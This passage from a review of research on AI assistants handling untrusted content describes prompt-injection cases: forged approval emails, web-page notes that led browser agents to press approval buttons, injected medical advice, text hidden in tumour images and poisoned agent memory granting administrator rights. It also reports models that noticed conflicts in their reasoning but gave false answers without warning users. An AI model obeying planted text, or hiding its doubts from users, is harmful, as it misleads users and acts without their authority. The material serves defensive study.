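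An assistant can also check a claim of permission against an independent record. If a message quotes the user giving permission, the assistant could look for the original in the user's Sent folder. A missing original would be good reason for suspicion, but not proof, because people delete mail.

*LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026) proposes a stricter design to prevent a closely related mistake. An assistant's software may replace a long conversation with a summary, and a program that authorises actions may then mistake the summary's account of what the user said for the user's own words. Under the design, that program receives only the user's own messages, which the software authenticates on arrival and keeps unchanged. A forged quotation in an email would therefore not count as the user's permission.

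*ContextLure* (2026) similarly recommends checking every tool call with outside effects against a separate record of permissions, because knowing where a statement came from does not establish permission to act on it. The paper does not test this design in a working product.

Asking the user to confirm is the simplest check, but a confirmation screen offers little protection if the assistant can answer it. In *The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026), a note on a web page led browser agents to a screen that asked the account holder to give access to an outside service. The agents pressed the approval button in all 73 attack runs that had no defence in place. The test covered two models and used a server that treated the agent's browser as the user's own session.

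Questioning the person who makes a claim does not verify it. *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer* (2026) describes models that correctly said they could not verify a user's claim to be their developer. But when the user asked for a test, a model could write the questions, decide what counted as a good answer and then declare the user verified. An assistant that emailed the refund's sender to ask whether the approval was real would have much the same problem.

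*Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) objects more broadly that any authorisation check relies on an estimate of the user's intention, because nobody can observe intention directly. This matters for a vague request like "handle my mail", but much less for the refund, because whether the department head approved it is a question of fact.

### Rival definitions of the problem

Other researchers would define prompt injection by who gave the instruction. In *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026), an indirect injection occurs when an assistant follows an instruction from an unauthenticated source and the resulting action does not serve the user's task. An oven temperature in a recipe comes from an unauthenticated source, but following it is harmless because it serves the task of cooking. Following an instruction in a customer's email to send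 all customer data to a stranger meets both conditions.

This definition fits the forged messages well because the user had asked for a summary, the forged text came from someone else, and sending a reply did not serve the task. The refund email is harder to classify. If the user has asked the assistant to pay approved refunds, paying this one serves the task only if the approval is real. The framework leaves such judgements to ideal functions, called oracles, that determine which text caused an action, where the text came from and whether the action serves the task. Siu and colleagues acknowledge that perfect oracles may not exist. Judging the refund would still require information about whether the head had approved it.

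The framework is also inconsistent about the details of a permitted action. In one example, a recipe website specifies which payment card a cooking assistant should use to buy ingredients. The paper calls this a violation, but under its formula, text from an unauthenticated source is acceptable whenever the resulting action serves the task, as this purchase does.

*Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026), written by much of the same team, argues against judging requests by their content. One of the researchers examined all 45 injection tasks in AgentDojo and WASP, a benchmark for web agents, and found a plausible legitimate version of each. Forwarding a login code, for instance, could be part of a theft or a favour to a trusted partner. One person's judgement is limited evidence, but it supports Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's view that detectors cannot determine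 from a request's text whether it is legitimate.

The paper also describes how a false claim of permission could outlast the task in which it appeared. A help-desk agent investigating a failed login reads a log entry, from a forged support address, that describes the user Bob as a verified administrator. The agent gives Bob administrator rights and records this in its memory, then trusts his requests in a later session because of that record. According to the researchers, the agent should have ignored the entry because its source had no authority to give orders. This rule works where an organisation can list who may grant rights, but it is harder to apply to a mailbox, where genuine and forged approvals arrive by the same route.

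Qu and colleagues propose a standard, intent-to-execution integrity, with four conditions. Every action must trace back to an authenticated user's instruction, data must not flow where it should not, irrelevant material must not sway the assistant's judgement, and tools must do only what is in their descriptions. A false claim of approval can cause a payment without violating any of these conditions. If the user told the assistant to pay approved refunds, the payment traces back to that instruction, no private data needs to leak, and the payment tool works as described. The judgement condition covers only additions that have no bearing on the right answer, and whether a sentence about approval has any bearing depends on whether it is true.

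The standard covers threats that the refund example leaves out, such as a malicious add-on that steals passwords while appearing to do its job. Qu and colleagues say it complements Siu and colleagues' framework, which assumes that tools are trustworthy. They also consider judgement the least developed of their four conditions, because an assistant often has to read untrusted material to decide anything.

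*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) shifts attention to how much authority an assistant can exercise in response to untrusted content. Restricting that authority can limit the damage even when nobody knows whether a claim is true. If the assistant could pay refunds of up to $200 without confirmation, a false approval could cost at most $200 per refund.

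## Experiments with false data that contains no instruction

A reminder that gives the wrong date for an appointment looks like a correct one. A filter for planted instructions has nothing to detect, because the message doesn't tell the assistant to do anything. The same is true of a wrong amount on an invoice or a wrong name in a contact list. The two detectors that Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested did little or no better than chance on emails without the usual wording of an attack, and a wrong date contains even less for a detector to find. Finding the error requires checking the message against an outside source, such as the clinic's schedule.

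A forged reminder can look the same to the assistant as a mistyped one, but checking a second source is more likely to reveal an honest mistake than a forgery. An honest mistake often appears in only one place, so another record may contradict it. An attacker can choose a false value that benefits them, such as a bank account number, and repeat it in several messages so that they agree.

### How often agents repeat a false tool return

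Yang and colleagues, whose altered search results about the first animal in orbit appeared earlier, ran their tests on 14 models with three tools. In each test they let the tool work normally and then changed the part of its return that bore on the answer:

- For web search, they used 418 factual questions and had a model rewrite the results around a false answer. A plausible version named a former German chancellor as the current one.
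- For a sub-agent (a second model that the first one asks for help), they used summaries of 45 papers and novels and replaced one main claim in each.
- For a code executor, which runs programs that the model writes, they used 300 arithmetic problems. They made the output between 1% and 100% too large, or shrank it by the same factor, and reversed the sign in half the problems.

They report two measures:

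adoption rate = runs in which the final answer uses the false content ÷ runs in which the false content reached the agent

override rate = the adoption rate on only those items that the model gets right without the tool

The averages for plausible errors were:

| Tool | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Sub-agent | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code executor | 35.5% | 33.5% |

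People give a model a search tool so that it will use what it finds, so adopting false data is not always a mistake. The override rate is better evidence of too much trust, because in those cases the model already had the right answer and replaced it with the false one.

Agents adopted cruder errors less often. When the search results gave an unrelated answer, such as "11" for the name of the chancellor, the adoption rate fell to 12.6%. In the arithmetic test, agents adopted 56.3% of plausible errors that kept the number's sign and 14.7% of those that reversed it. A mistyped digit in an invoice is more like an error that keeps the sign.

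The search test was harsh in that the researchers removed the correct answer from the altered results. An agent that searched again was therefore unlikely to find it and had only its existing knowledge to guard against the false data.

In a smaller test, four stronger models (Grok 4.6, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5) received 90 of the search questions. Their adoption rates ran from 48.9% to 59.3% and their override rates from 33.3% to 40.0%. The override rates are rough because there were so few questions, and Sonnet 5's could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 55%. All four models did better than the 14-model average, but none came close to ignoring the false results.

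In the experiment with the highest rate, seven models answered multiple-choice questions about long documents using a sub-agent's report. The researchers had changed one decisive sentence in the report, and the models chose the matching wrong answer in 94.7% of runs. An assistant that hands a long contract to a sub-agent and reads only the report is in a similar position.

### Doubts that did not reach the user

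Some models gave a false answer even when their reasoning included a mention of a conflict. Yang and colleagues examined the final reasoning in runs where the model adopted a false result from the code executor. For two Qwen models, which expose their full reasoning, it included a mention of a conflict in 87.9% and 96.0% of these runs, and the correct value in 73.0% and 64.2%. The smaller model's final answers never included a warning to the user, and the larger model's did in 12 of 173 runs.

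The conflict figures are somewhat high because they include remarks about rounding or formatting. There is less evidence for other models, because GPT and Gemini models provide only summaries of their reasoning. One Gemini model had readable summaries for only 3 of its 214 adopting runs with the executor.

Across all 14 models, only 4.2% of the search and arithmetic answers that repeated false content included a warning. Excluding Muse Glimmer, which warned the user in about half of its search answers of this kind, the rate was 1.5%. A user who saw only the answers would therefore have had little reason to check them.

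### Instructions to check and labels for reliability

Yang and colleagues then gave six of the models an extra instruction about conflicting information. The table shows the average adoption rate for plausible errors:

| Added instruction | Web search | Sub-agent | Code executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4% | 39.0% | 40.2% |
| Compare the return with existing knowledge | 67.6% | 29.3% | 31.2% |
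| Check conflicts through further tool use | 70.0% | 35.2% | 30.4% |
| Tell the user about conflicts | 72.0% | 38.0% | 38.6% |

Asking models to compare the returned data with their own knowledge had the largest effect on search and sub-agents, but it also made them doubt correct information. Their accuracy with correct search results fell from 94.2% to 90.9%. The researchers prefer asking for further checks because it caused no such loss, though it still left seven in ten false search answers in place.

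Labels had less effect. The researchers attached a reliability label to each search result and told the models to consider it. Adoption was 70.3% with the label "Low" and 74.9% with "High", compared with 75.4% without a label. Naming a source, such as Reuters or Reddit, lowered adoption to between 71.1% and 72.4%. When the models were not told to consider the labels, no label had a statistically clear average effect.

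I would not conclude from this that models can't use reliability labels. The test gave every result in a search the same label, so the models could not compare a low-rated result with a high-rated one. A model given only one answer, marked "Low", has to use that answer, rely on its own memory or respond that it doesn't know.

Retraining did not solve the problem either. The most successful method lowered search adoption by 4.7 percentage points in one model, and some methods raised it in other models.

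### Whether a tool return carries more authority than plain text

One possible explanation for these results is that models give special weight to anything a tool returns. Bronder (2026), in *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?*, tested this on one model, Claude Opus 5. The user named an item and asked for its colour code, and the model could answer with one of three codes or abstain. A record or statement earlier in the conversation gave a code, which was usually wrong.

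In the first study, Opus 5 gave the false code in 14 of 24 conversations when the code came in a tool return, and in 0 of 22 when it came in an earlier statement by the assistant. In a repeat four days later, the counts were 7 of 24 and 0 of 24. This smaller difference is still unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0047), but the rate for tool returns had halved under the same model name and settings.

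The tool return's apparent advantage disappeared in the third study. Bronder suspected that the earlier comparison was unfair, because the user had asked the model to retrieve a record and only the tool return looked like one. This time the user announced two records in advance, and both arrived in the same final message, one as a tool return and the other as ordinary text. Opus 5 gave the false code in 57 of 60 conversations when the tool return contained it and in 60 of 60 when the plain text did. Because the plain text reached the maximum, the study could not have shown an advantage for the tool return, so it doesn't prove that the two have equal weight.

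Yang and colleagues also found mixed results. False search content had about the same effect whether it came from the tool or from the user (75.4% and 77.4%). False arithmetic results misled six models in 40.2% of runs when they came from the code executor, but in only 1.8% when the user supplied the number. The two arithmetic conditions also differed in whether the model had a tool to call, so the channel alone does not explain the gap.

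Bronder's first study included a version in which the tool return marked the record as "unchecked". Opus 5 gave the false code in 15 of 24 conversations with this version, one more than without the mark. When the record was correct, the model gave its code in only 3 of 12 conversations, down from 11 of 12 without the mark. The marked version also added nine other fields and changed the order of the record, so the word "unchecked" may not have caused the drop in correct answers.

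In a separate run, Opus 5 had a second tool that could look up the true code. It used the tool in all 144 conversations and answered correctly every time, including in the 96 designed to test for a false code. The tool was free and never wrong, unlike most real sources.

All of these results come from one model and one artificial task with meaningless item names. The model also had no evidence that the record was false. As Bronder points out, repeating the code may simply have been a competent way to do the task.

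### Errors that a second look could expose

In *When Tools Silently Lie*, Tao and Yin (2026) had agents answer questions about small tables of sales, stock, marketing campaigns and clinics. Software between the agent and its tools changed a tool's output but not the table itself, so the agent could still find the truth. For example, an agent asked to find the store with the highest revenue might receive the right amount, $450,000, attached to the wrong store. Checking whether the amount was reasonable would not reveal the error, so the agent would have to go back to the rows.

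Three agent frameworks using a GPT model on 118 tasks succeeded 92 to 99% of the time with correct returns and 59 to 67% of the time when the software altered them. The drop ranged from 26 to 39 percentage points across the frameworks. These figures include the 14 to 26% of runs in which the agent never received an altered return, so the effect on agents that did receive one was probably larger.

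Tao and Yin then compared ways to recover, using Claude Haiku 4.5 on the same tasks:

| Method | Success when one return was false |
|---|---|
| One attempt | 89% |
| A second attempt that did not see the first answer | 100% |
| A second attempt told to verify the first answer | 90% |
| Verification plus a checklist of common errors | 97% |

Starting again worked at least as well as asking for verification, probably because the software altered only one return per task, so the second attempt usually received clean data. The ranking of the verification methods is less certain. When two people rescored 20 of the tasks, they judged that verification without the checklist had succeeded in all of them, whereas the automatic score had been 80%. A second attempt roughly doubled the time taken, from 17 to 36 seconds.

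When the software could also alter data returned later, checking became much less dependable. In 1,572 such runs, agents checked and still gave the false answer 101 times. In 78 of those cases, every relevant check had also returned altered data. A smaller experiment on public tables isolated the altered checks as the cause. Agents recovered in 95 of 96 runs when the second look returned clean data, but in none when all the relevant data was altered.

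An extra check therefore helps only if it uses evidence that the error hasn't affected. Tao and Yin acknowledge that their own checks always went back to the same tables and would have missed a mistake in the tables themselves. Similarly, if the assistant created a calendar entry from the clinic's mistaken reminder, checking the calendar will appear to confirm the date.

### How far this applies to personal records

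None of these experiments used a real person's accounts. Their percentages don't measure how often a user should expect wrong answers, because the researchers deliberately falsified the returns, whereas most entries in a calendar are right. If one reminder in 200 had the wrong date and the assistant believed them all, it would be wrong 0.5% of the time. An assistant that refused to believe reminders would be far less useful. Usually believing a mostly accurate feed can be sensible, provided the assistant checks before taking an action where a mistake would do serious harm.

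The bigger difference is that a model knows something about chancellors and arithmetic but nothing about a particular user's dentist. In the sub-agent test, models adopted false claims for 24.0% of papers published before their training data ended and 55.4% of papers published afterwards. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, found a similar gradient in agents that read back their own stored notes. When every note an agent retrieved was false, it copied the falsehood 71.1% of the time for the facts that models knew least well and 41.1% for those they knew best. Models would probably copy false personal records at a rate near the upper end of this range, though no one has measured this directly. The override rate doesn't apply to most personal facts, because the model has no correct answer to give up.

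The instruction to check conflicts also no longer helps with the newer papers, where adoption was 58.2% without it and 58.3% with it. This is because it asks the model to check again only if the returned data conflicts with what the model knows or with the task. A wrong appointment date would not conflict with either.

An assistant also has to do more than reject bad data. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that received correct search results, misleading ones or none. GPT-4o scored 65.8 with correct results, 2.8 with misleading ones and 52.7 with none, on a scale where 100 means a perfect match with the right answer. Ignoring the misleading results would have helped a great deal, but only because GPT-4o could often answer from memory. An assistant that distrusts a reminder can't recall the appointment from memory, so its best options are to check another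 source or ask the user.

Models do only moderately well at checking personal records against each other. Yang, Schonlau and Sucholutsky (2026), in *Selective QA over Conflicting Multi-Source Personal Memory*, simulated 480 people whose profiles, plans, self-reports, logs and device records disagreed about things like work and exercise. The best model that relied on a prompt alone answered 70.0% of questions correctly. Telling models how each source tended to err added between 0.8 and 5.9 percentage points. A statistical method reached 80.3%, but it had learned those errors from examples with known answers, which a real user's assistant would rarely have.

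In the same study, choosing the answer that most records agreed on scored about 69%, while picking the single best source for each question scored 77.3%, because several sources can be wrong in the same direction. Chen and colleagues found that accepting only notes that agreed with the existing ones favored false notes when most of the existing notes were already false.

Sometimes records conflict and don't support a single answer. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) wrote 541 such cases for *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer*, including one in which a written insurance policy conflicts with a verbal exception. Five models were better at noticing these conflicts than at softening their advice or asking the user a useful question.

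An accurate record can cause the same kind of harm if it belongs to someone else. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026), a customer lookup sometimes listed another customer ahead of the one asking for help. Agents then changed the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations, mostly without questioning the record. Hiding most of each customer's details nearly eliminated these errors, but agents often read out the other customer's street when they asked the user which account was theirs. Having the server check the user's street worked better. With users who knew their street and answered truthfully, it prevented changes to the wrong account, and agents completed almost as many requests as when the lookup returned only one customer.

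## Experiments and reports on health records and wearables

In January 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic began letting users in the United States connect their assistants to medical records and to data from phones and watches. Errors are a more common problem in these feeds than planted instructions. A watch's estimate of its wearer's fitness can be wrong, and a medicine can stay on a clinic's list long after the patient stopped taking it.

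### What ChatGPT and Claude can read

OpenAI announced an early version of ChatGPT Health on 7 January 2026 (*Introducing ChatGPT Health*) and launched it more widely on 23 July (*Launching Health in ChatGPT*). According to OpenAI's help page *Health in ChatGPT*, the product can now read Apple Health on iPhones, Health Connect on Android phones, supported US patient portals, and records from One Medical (a chain of clinics) and Function Health (a company that arranges lab tests).

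Claude offers similar connections to US subscribers on its Pro and Max plans. Anthropic announced links to Function, Apple Health, Health Connect and HealthEx, a startup that gathers a patient's records in one place. MacRumors' *Claude AI iPhone App Can Now Connect to Apple Health* (2026) lists movement, sleep and activity patterns among the data users can share.

Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic unveils Claude for Healthcare, expands life science features*, describes the path from a clinic to Claude:

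1. The user turns on the HealthEx connector, verifies their identity and connects their patient portal logins.
2. HealthEx merges the records from different clinics.
3. When the user asks a health question, Claude requests the categories that seem relevant, such as medications or doctors' notes.
4. HealthEx returns those parts of the record, and Claude uses them in its answer.

Anthropic's *HealthEx* lists nine tools for step 3, including separate ones for medications, lab results, allergies and vital signs. It also warns that Anthropic cannot verify that a connector's tools will work as intended or stay the same.

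Fetching only some categories protects privacy, but it can hide a contradiction. If the medication list still includes a blood thinner and only a doctor's note records that the patient stopped taking it, an assistant that fetched only the list would repeat the error. Kahn reports that Claude can offer to search more widely when it isn't obvious what is relevant, but it may not do so for a question about medications, since the medication list would seem the obvious place to look.

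A wearable maker's software turns the sensor's signals into a figure such as a heart rate. The maker's app writes that figure to Apple Health or Health Connect, and the assistant reads it from there. OpenAI notes that some makers' own scores may not transfer, and that apps may calculate the same measure differently.

ChatGPT cannot change a clinic's records or write to either phone's health data store, but it can update its own Health profile, which lists the user's conditions, medications and family history. Some connectors for Claude can do more. For example, athletedata, a third-party connector, can send workouts to a watch, so a bad reading could affect a training plan. *Anthropic’s health lead puts paperwork ahead of autonomous care decisions* (Deans, 2026) reports that Syed Mohiuddin, Anthropic's health lead, says acting for patients requires more complete records and stronger validation.

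Wrong data can also affect users who never asked about their health. ChatGPT can send an update when new records arrive or it detects a trend, and it can use a listed allergy to choose a restaurant. At the July launch, it asked for permission by default before using connected health data. Since September, new connections have followed the user's general plugin setting, according to an earlier version of OpenAI's *Health in ChatGPT*. That setting defaults to "Allow low-risk actions", so a user who changes nothing may get fewer chances to notice which data an answer relies on.

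### Where wrong or hostile content can enter

| Entry point | Example of an honest error | Who could plant false content |
|---|---|---|
| Copied notes | A clinician pastes last year's note into today's, including a problem that has cleared up | Anyone who could alter the earlier note |
| Wrong-patient entries | Staff file a result under someone with a similar name | Mainly people with access to the clinic's system |
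| Uploaded PDFs | Software misreads a table in a scanned letter | Whoever made or edited the file |
| Free-text fields | A patient misremembers a dose on a form | Patients, outside clinics, and anyone else whose text the clinic imports |
| Third-party apps | An app records a weight of 154 pounds as 154 kilograms | The developer of any app with permission to write |
| Sensor error | A loose strap disturbs the reading, or somebody else wears the watch | Someone who can get hold of the device |

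Planted instructions are most plausible where outsiders can add text. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* (Goh, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a viewpoint article about hospital software, warns that an attacker could put instructions in imported clinical notes or outside documents. If the clinic's portal released the same note to the patient, the patient's own assistant could read it too. The article does not include a test of this attack.

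Google's and Apple's health data stores both accept data from many companies' apps. Google's *Learn about Health Connect* gives the example of a nutrition app that reads a step count written by a fitness app. According to Apple's *Health App & Privacy*, an app must request permission to write to Apple's store. Sending someone a false heart rate is therefore harder than sending them an email, because an attacker would have to persuade the user to install an app and approve its access, or tamper with an app the user already has.

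A workout's title or an attached comment could contain an instruction, unlike a heart rate, which is only a number. OpenAI's help page doesn't specify whether such text reaches the model.

### How often the data is wrong

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic gives an error rate for medical records in its launch announcement. OpenAI warns that a medication may remain listed after the user stops taking it, and advises checking important details against the original source. Even with an error rate of 1% per entry, a summary of 30 entries would have a 26% chance of containing at least one error, if errors were independent.

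VO2 max, a common wearable reading, is the greatest amount of oxygen a person's body can use during exercise. Measuring it properly requires a treadmill and a mask, so an Apple Watch only estimates it. Independent researchers have found that these estimates can run low by an average of 13%, according to *I let ChatGPT analyze a decade of my Apple Watch data*, a Washington Post column published in The Philadelphia Inquirer. Apple says its fitness measures have been validated.

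For someone with a true VO2 max of 40, an error of that size would give:

40 × (1 − 0.13) = 34.8

If the watch always read 13% low for this person, it would make them look less fit than other people but still show their own progress correctly. A true rise from 40 to 44 would appear as a rise from 34.8 to 38.3, which is also 10%. A new watch with a different error would spoil that comparison too. The 13% is an average, so the error for any one wearer could be much larger or smaller.

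### False advice in real discharge notes

In a study published in The Lancet Digital Health in February 2026, Omar, Sorin and colleagues tested how often models accept false medical advice. *Can Medical AI Lie?*, from the lead researchers' institution, Mount Sinai, describes the three kinds of text they used: real hospital discharge notes with one invented recommendation added, health myths from Reddit, and 300 short scenarios written by physicians. In one altered note, the invented recommendation was that patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus drink cold milk.

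Dennstädt reports in *Medical False Statements* that the models accepted the false advice in 46.1% of cases with discharge notes and 8.9% with Reddit posts. These rates are for plainly worded questions. Dennstädt counts 20 models and more than 3.4 million prompts, and Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) also reports 20 models. Mount Sinai's announcement gives nine models and more than a million prompts, and doesn't explain the difference.

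Science-Based Medicine gives an example of the plain question, which asked the model to review a recommendation and indicate whether it contained anything medically incorrect. Few users would ask that about their own discharge note, and they are more likely to ask for a summary. A model that overlooks an error when asked to find one would probably also repeat it in a summary, but the experiment didn't measure this.

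Dennstädt and Science-Based Medicine both attribute the gap between notes and posts largely to formal clinical language. That may be part of the reason, but the notes and posts also contained different claims. Some of the invented advice in the notes was mild, such as avoiding citrus before a lab test. The Reddit myths included using garlic as a rectal treatment, which a model could more easily recognise as wrong. Models also rarely accepted the false claims in the physicians' scenarios, which is hard to explain if clinical language was the main cause. A fairer test would put the same false claim in a discharge note and a Reddit post.

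Adding a senior clinician's endorsement to the question raised acceptance across all three sets from 32% to 35%. Claiming that many people supported the statement lowered acceptance by almost 20 percentage points.

GPT-4o accepted 10.6% of the false statements, while the much smaller Gemma-3-4B-it accepted up to 64%. MediPhi, a medical model, accepted none, but only because it refused to answer almost everything. Science-Based Medicine notes that the researchers could not tell whether a correct answer came from real checking or from general caution. Newer models have replaced GPT-4o, so its score is weak evidence about current ones.

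A connected account could easily contain this kind of error, because patients receive discharge notes as part of their records. The researchers found the low Reddit rate encouraging because patients usually write to chatbots in similar informal language. The rate is less reassuring for patients who connect their records, because the assistant then also reads clinical language.

### Medical advice changed by injected text

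A study from December 2025 reports a much higher success rate, but its attacks did not come through a health record. Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, simulated conversations between patients and three small commercial models. They used 12 medical scenarios and ran each one three times per model, both with and without an injection:

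12 scenarios × 3 models × 3 runs = 108 injected conversations

The models gave the unsafe recommendation the attack aimed for in 102 of the 108 conversations with an injection (94.4%), and gave unsafe recommendations in 4 of the 108 without one. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite gave the targeted recommendation in every conversation with an injection. Claude 3 Haiku gave it in 30 of 36, and refused all three attempts to make it recommend thalidomide, a drug that causes severe birth defects, to a pregnant patient. Two turns after the original recommendation, the unsafe advice was still present in 75 of the 108 conversations with an injection.

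The researchers' software added the planted text to the patient's own message at the third turn. Some versions used details from the conversation to make a product seem suitable. Others included invented research or guidelines supporting a dangerous drug.

A smaller test on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulated malicious code in the user's browser that changed the first message before it reached the model. The thalidomide attack worked in all five conversations with GPT-5, all five with Gemini and four of five with Claude. With only five runs per model, a perfect score is compatible with a true success rate as low as about 48%.

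Lee and colleagues put the false guidelines in the user's message, which models learn to treat as more authoritative than a tool return or an uploaded file. A letter or PDF in a patient's record could contain the same guidelines, but the assistant would receive them in one of those less authoritative forms. The 94.4% rate is therefore better evidence about a compromised browser or app than about a personal data feed.

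The overall count is also more reliable than the breakdown by severity. The paper classes five scenarios as extremely harmful and four as "high", which should give 45 and 36 injected conversations, but it reports results for 36 in the first group and 45 in the second.

### Instructions written into medical images

Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, tested whether planted text could make a model overlook cancer in an image. They used 18 images with confirmed tumours, including scans, skin photographs and microscope slides. The planted text appeared in the accompanying prompt, in the image itself, or in an image shown just before it.

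| Model | Tumours missed without planted text | Tumours missed with planted text | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% | 33% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% | 67% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% | 51% |

The attack success rate here is roughly the increase in missed tumours compared with no attack, since the models already missed many. Text that was tiny or nearly the same colour as its background worked about as well as obvious text on GPT-4o and Reka Core. Low contrast made the attack much less effective on the two Claude models, perhaps because they could not read the text.

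Telling Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer ethically reduced the attack success rate from 64.8% to 27.8%, but neither this instruction nor a second model acting as supervisor protected the other three models. All four models date from 2024, so the rates are mainly of historical interest. The test also used only one image per patient, much less than a radiologist would examine.

Medical images are still a relevant route for injection. Clusmann and colleagues point out that hospitals often receive scans from outside imaging providers, sometimes on an unprotected disc. If a patient uploaded one of those images to an assistant, any text in it would bypass the hospital's checks. Uploads and email attachments seem more likely routes than HealthEx, whose published tool list includes none specifically for images.

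### An F for heart health

In January 2026, a Washington Post columnist gave ChatGPT access to a decade of Apple Watch data, including 29 million steps and 6 million heartbeat measurements. When the columnist asked for simple scores for heart health and longevity, ChatGPT gave an F. The columnist's doctor rejected the grade and considered the risk of a heart attack so low that insurance probably wouldn't pay for an extra fitness test. The cardiologist Eric Topol called the analysis "baseless".

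ChatGPT had misread genuine data, some of it unreliable, from a feed that no one had attacked. ChatGPT relied heavily on the watch's estimate of VO2 max and also emphasised heart-rate variability, which Topol considers imprecise. The columnist's resting heart rate appeared to change sharply with each new watch, which suggests the watches measured it differently.

When the columnist connected medical records, which gave ChatGPT weight, blood pressure and cholesterol readings, the grade rose only to a D. Asking again produced grades from F to B. ChatGPT sometimes failed to account for the columnist's age or recent blood tests. The underlying data had not changed, so the feed did not explain the swings in the grade. OpenAI said that it could not reproduce them and that ChatGPT might weigh the data sources slightly differently each time.

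Claude was less alarming but had some of the same problems. It first gave a C and later varied between C and B−, and the columnist thought it also gave too much weight to the VO2 max estimate. The doctor ordered a further blood test for lipoprotein(a), a risk factor for heart disease that neither assistant had suggested checking.

This is one person's experience with an early version of the product. A letter grade for heart health also has no agreed medical meaning, so asking for one encouraged a more confident answer than the data could support. OpenAI has since introduced newer models and says that physicians tested Health in ChatGPT extensively before the July launch, but its announcement gives no error rate for interpreting wearable data. A user can repeat the columnist's simplest check by asking the same question in several new conversations. If the answers differ widely, that is a good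 reason to distrust all of them, but consistent answers could still share the same mistake.

### The missing test of a wearable attack

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no published controlled test of an attack through a wearable feed. Researchers could run one without real patients. They could create 200 artificial users, each with a year of heart-rate, sleep and activity data, and use an app to write the data to the health store on test phones. Each user would have four versions:

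- accurate data
- an honest error, such as a jump in resting heart rate after a change of watch
- false values planted to suggest a particular conclusion, such as that the user sleeps badly
- accurate numbers with a harmless test instruction in a text field, such as a workout's title

The assistant would answer the same questions several times for each version. The researchers would record whether the altered data reached the model, whether the answer repeated the false conclusion or warned about the data, and whether the assistant acted on it, for example by changing a training plan.

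Accurate data would sometimes lead to the same false conclusion, as the columnist's varying grades suggest. The effect of the attack is therefore a difference:

effect = rate of the false conclusion with planted data − rate with accurate data

If the assistant reported poor sleep in 45% of answers based on planted data and 30% of those based on accurate data, the attack would account for 15 percentage points. Without the accurate data for comparison, a tester would wrongly attribute all 45% to the attack.

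Two hundred users per version would be enough for a reasonable first study. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 20% at the usual 5% significance level, researchers comparing two independent groups need about:

7.84 × (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.8) / 0.1² = 196 users in each group

A later round should let the attacker see the assistant's answers and adjust the planted values. The study should also report how often the assistant rejects accurate readings.

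### Checks for health data

Software outside the model can check units, ranges and dates automatically. The other checks often need the user or the clinic.

| Check | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Units | A glucose reading of 5.5 mmol/L (about 99 mg/dL) treated as 5.5 mg/dL | A wrong number in the right unit |
| Plausible range | A resting heart rate of 600 | A VO2 max that is 13% too low but still believable |
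| Patient identity | A lab result with someone else's date of birth | Readings from a watch that somebody else wore |
| Date | An old diagnosis presented as current | An old diagnosis copied into a note with today's date |
| Second source | A dose that differs between the clinic and the pharmacy | An error that both took from the same prescription |
| Original document | A mistake made while scanning or summarising | A mistake in the document itself |

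A range check with narrow limits based on the user's own history will catch more sensor errors, but it will also flag genuine signs of illness. Software that silently deletes unusual readings could remove the ones a doctor most needs to see. It is better to keep the reading, mark it as doubtful and ask the user to measure again, or to seek help at once if they have worrying symptoms.

A second source is useful only if it is independent, as in Tao and Yin's experiments on altered tool returns. Three clinics may list the same wrong diagnosis because two of them copied it from the first, and a merged record can make the copies look like independent agreement. A blood pressure cuff or laboratory test is a better check on a wearable reading than a second app that reads from the same watch.

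Checking the original document, as OpenAI advises, would not have exposed the false recommendations in the study by Omar and colleagues, because the discharge notes themselves contained them. Catching them requires a clinician or a reliable medical reference. Goh and colleagues recommend letting hospital software draft changes to a medication list but requiring a clinician's approval before it makes them. A patient's assistant could follow a similar rule by never advising the patient to start, stop or change a medicine based on a record alone.

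Correcting health information in one assistant may not correct it anywhere else. If a user tells ChatGPT that they no longer take a medicine, ChatGPT can update its Health profile, but the clinic's medication list stays the same. Claude or any other assistant connected to that clinic could still read the old entry until the user gets the clinic to change it.

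## Marking where content came from

A clinic's letter and a stranger's email both reach an assistant as text, and the model has to rely largely on the wording to determine how far to trust each. The mail software has better information, including which account received a message and often which domain sent it. A provenance label is a mark that software outside the model attaches to the text to pass on some of that information. Developers have put these labels in the text itself, trained models to act on them, and built them into the model's internal calculations.

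### Symbols around and between the words

The simplest label is a pair of symbols around the outside text, plus an instruction not to obey anything between them. Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, compared three versions of this idea:

- Delimiting puts a symbol before and after the text.
- Datamarking replaces every space with a symbol, so that the whole text carries the mark.
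- Encoding converts the text into a code such as base64, which a capable model can read but which looks nothing like a user's request.

When GPT-3.5 Turbo summarised documents, delimiting cut the attack success rate by about half, datamarking cut it to about 3%, and encoding cut it to zero. The researchers advised against delimiting because an attacker who learns the symbols can imitate them. GPT-3.5 Turbo also made many more mistakes on encoded text, though GPT-4 mostly handled it well. The attacks were simple, since all 1,000 test documents contained some variation on an order to reply with a single keyword.

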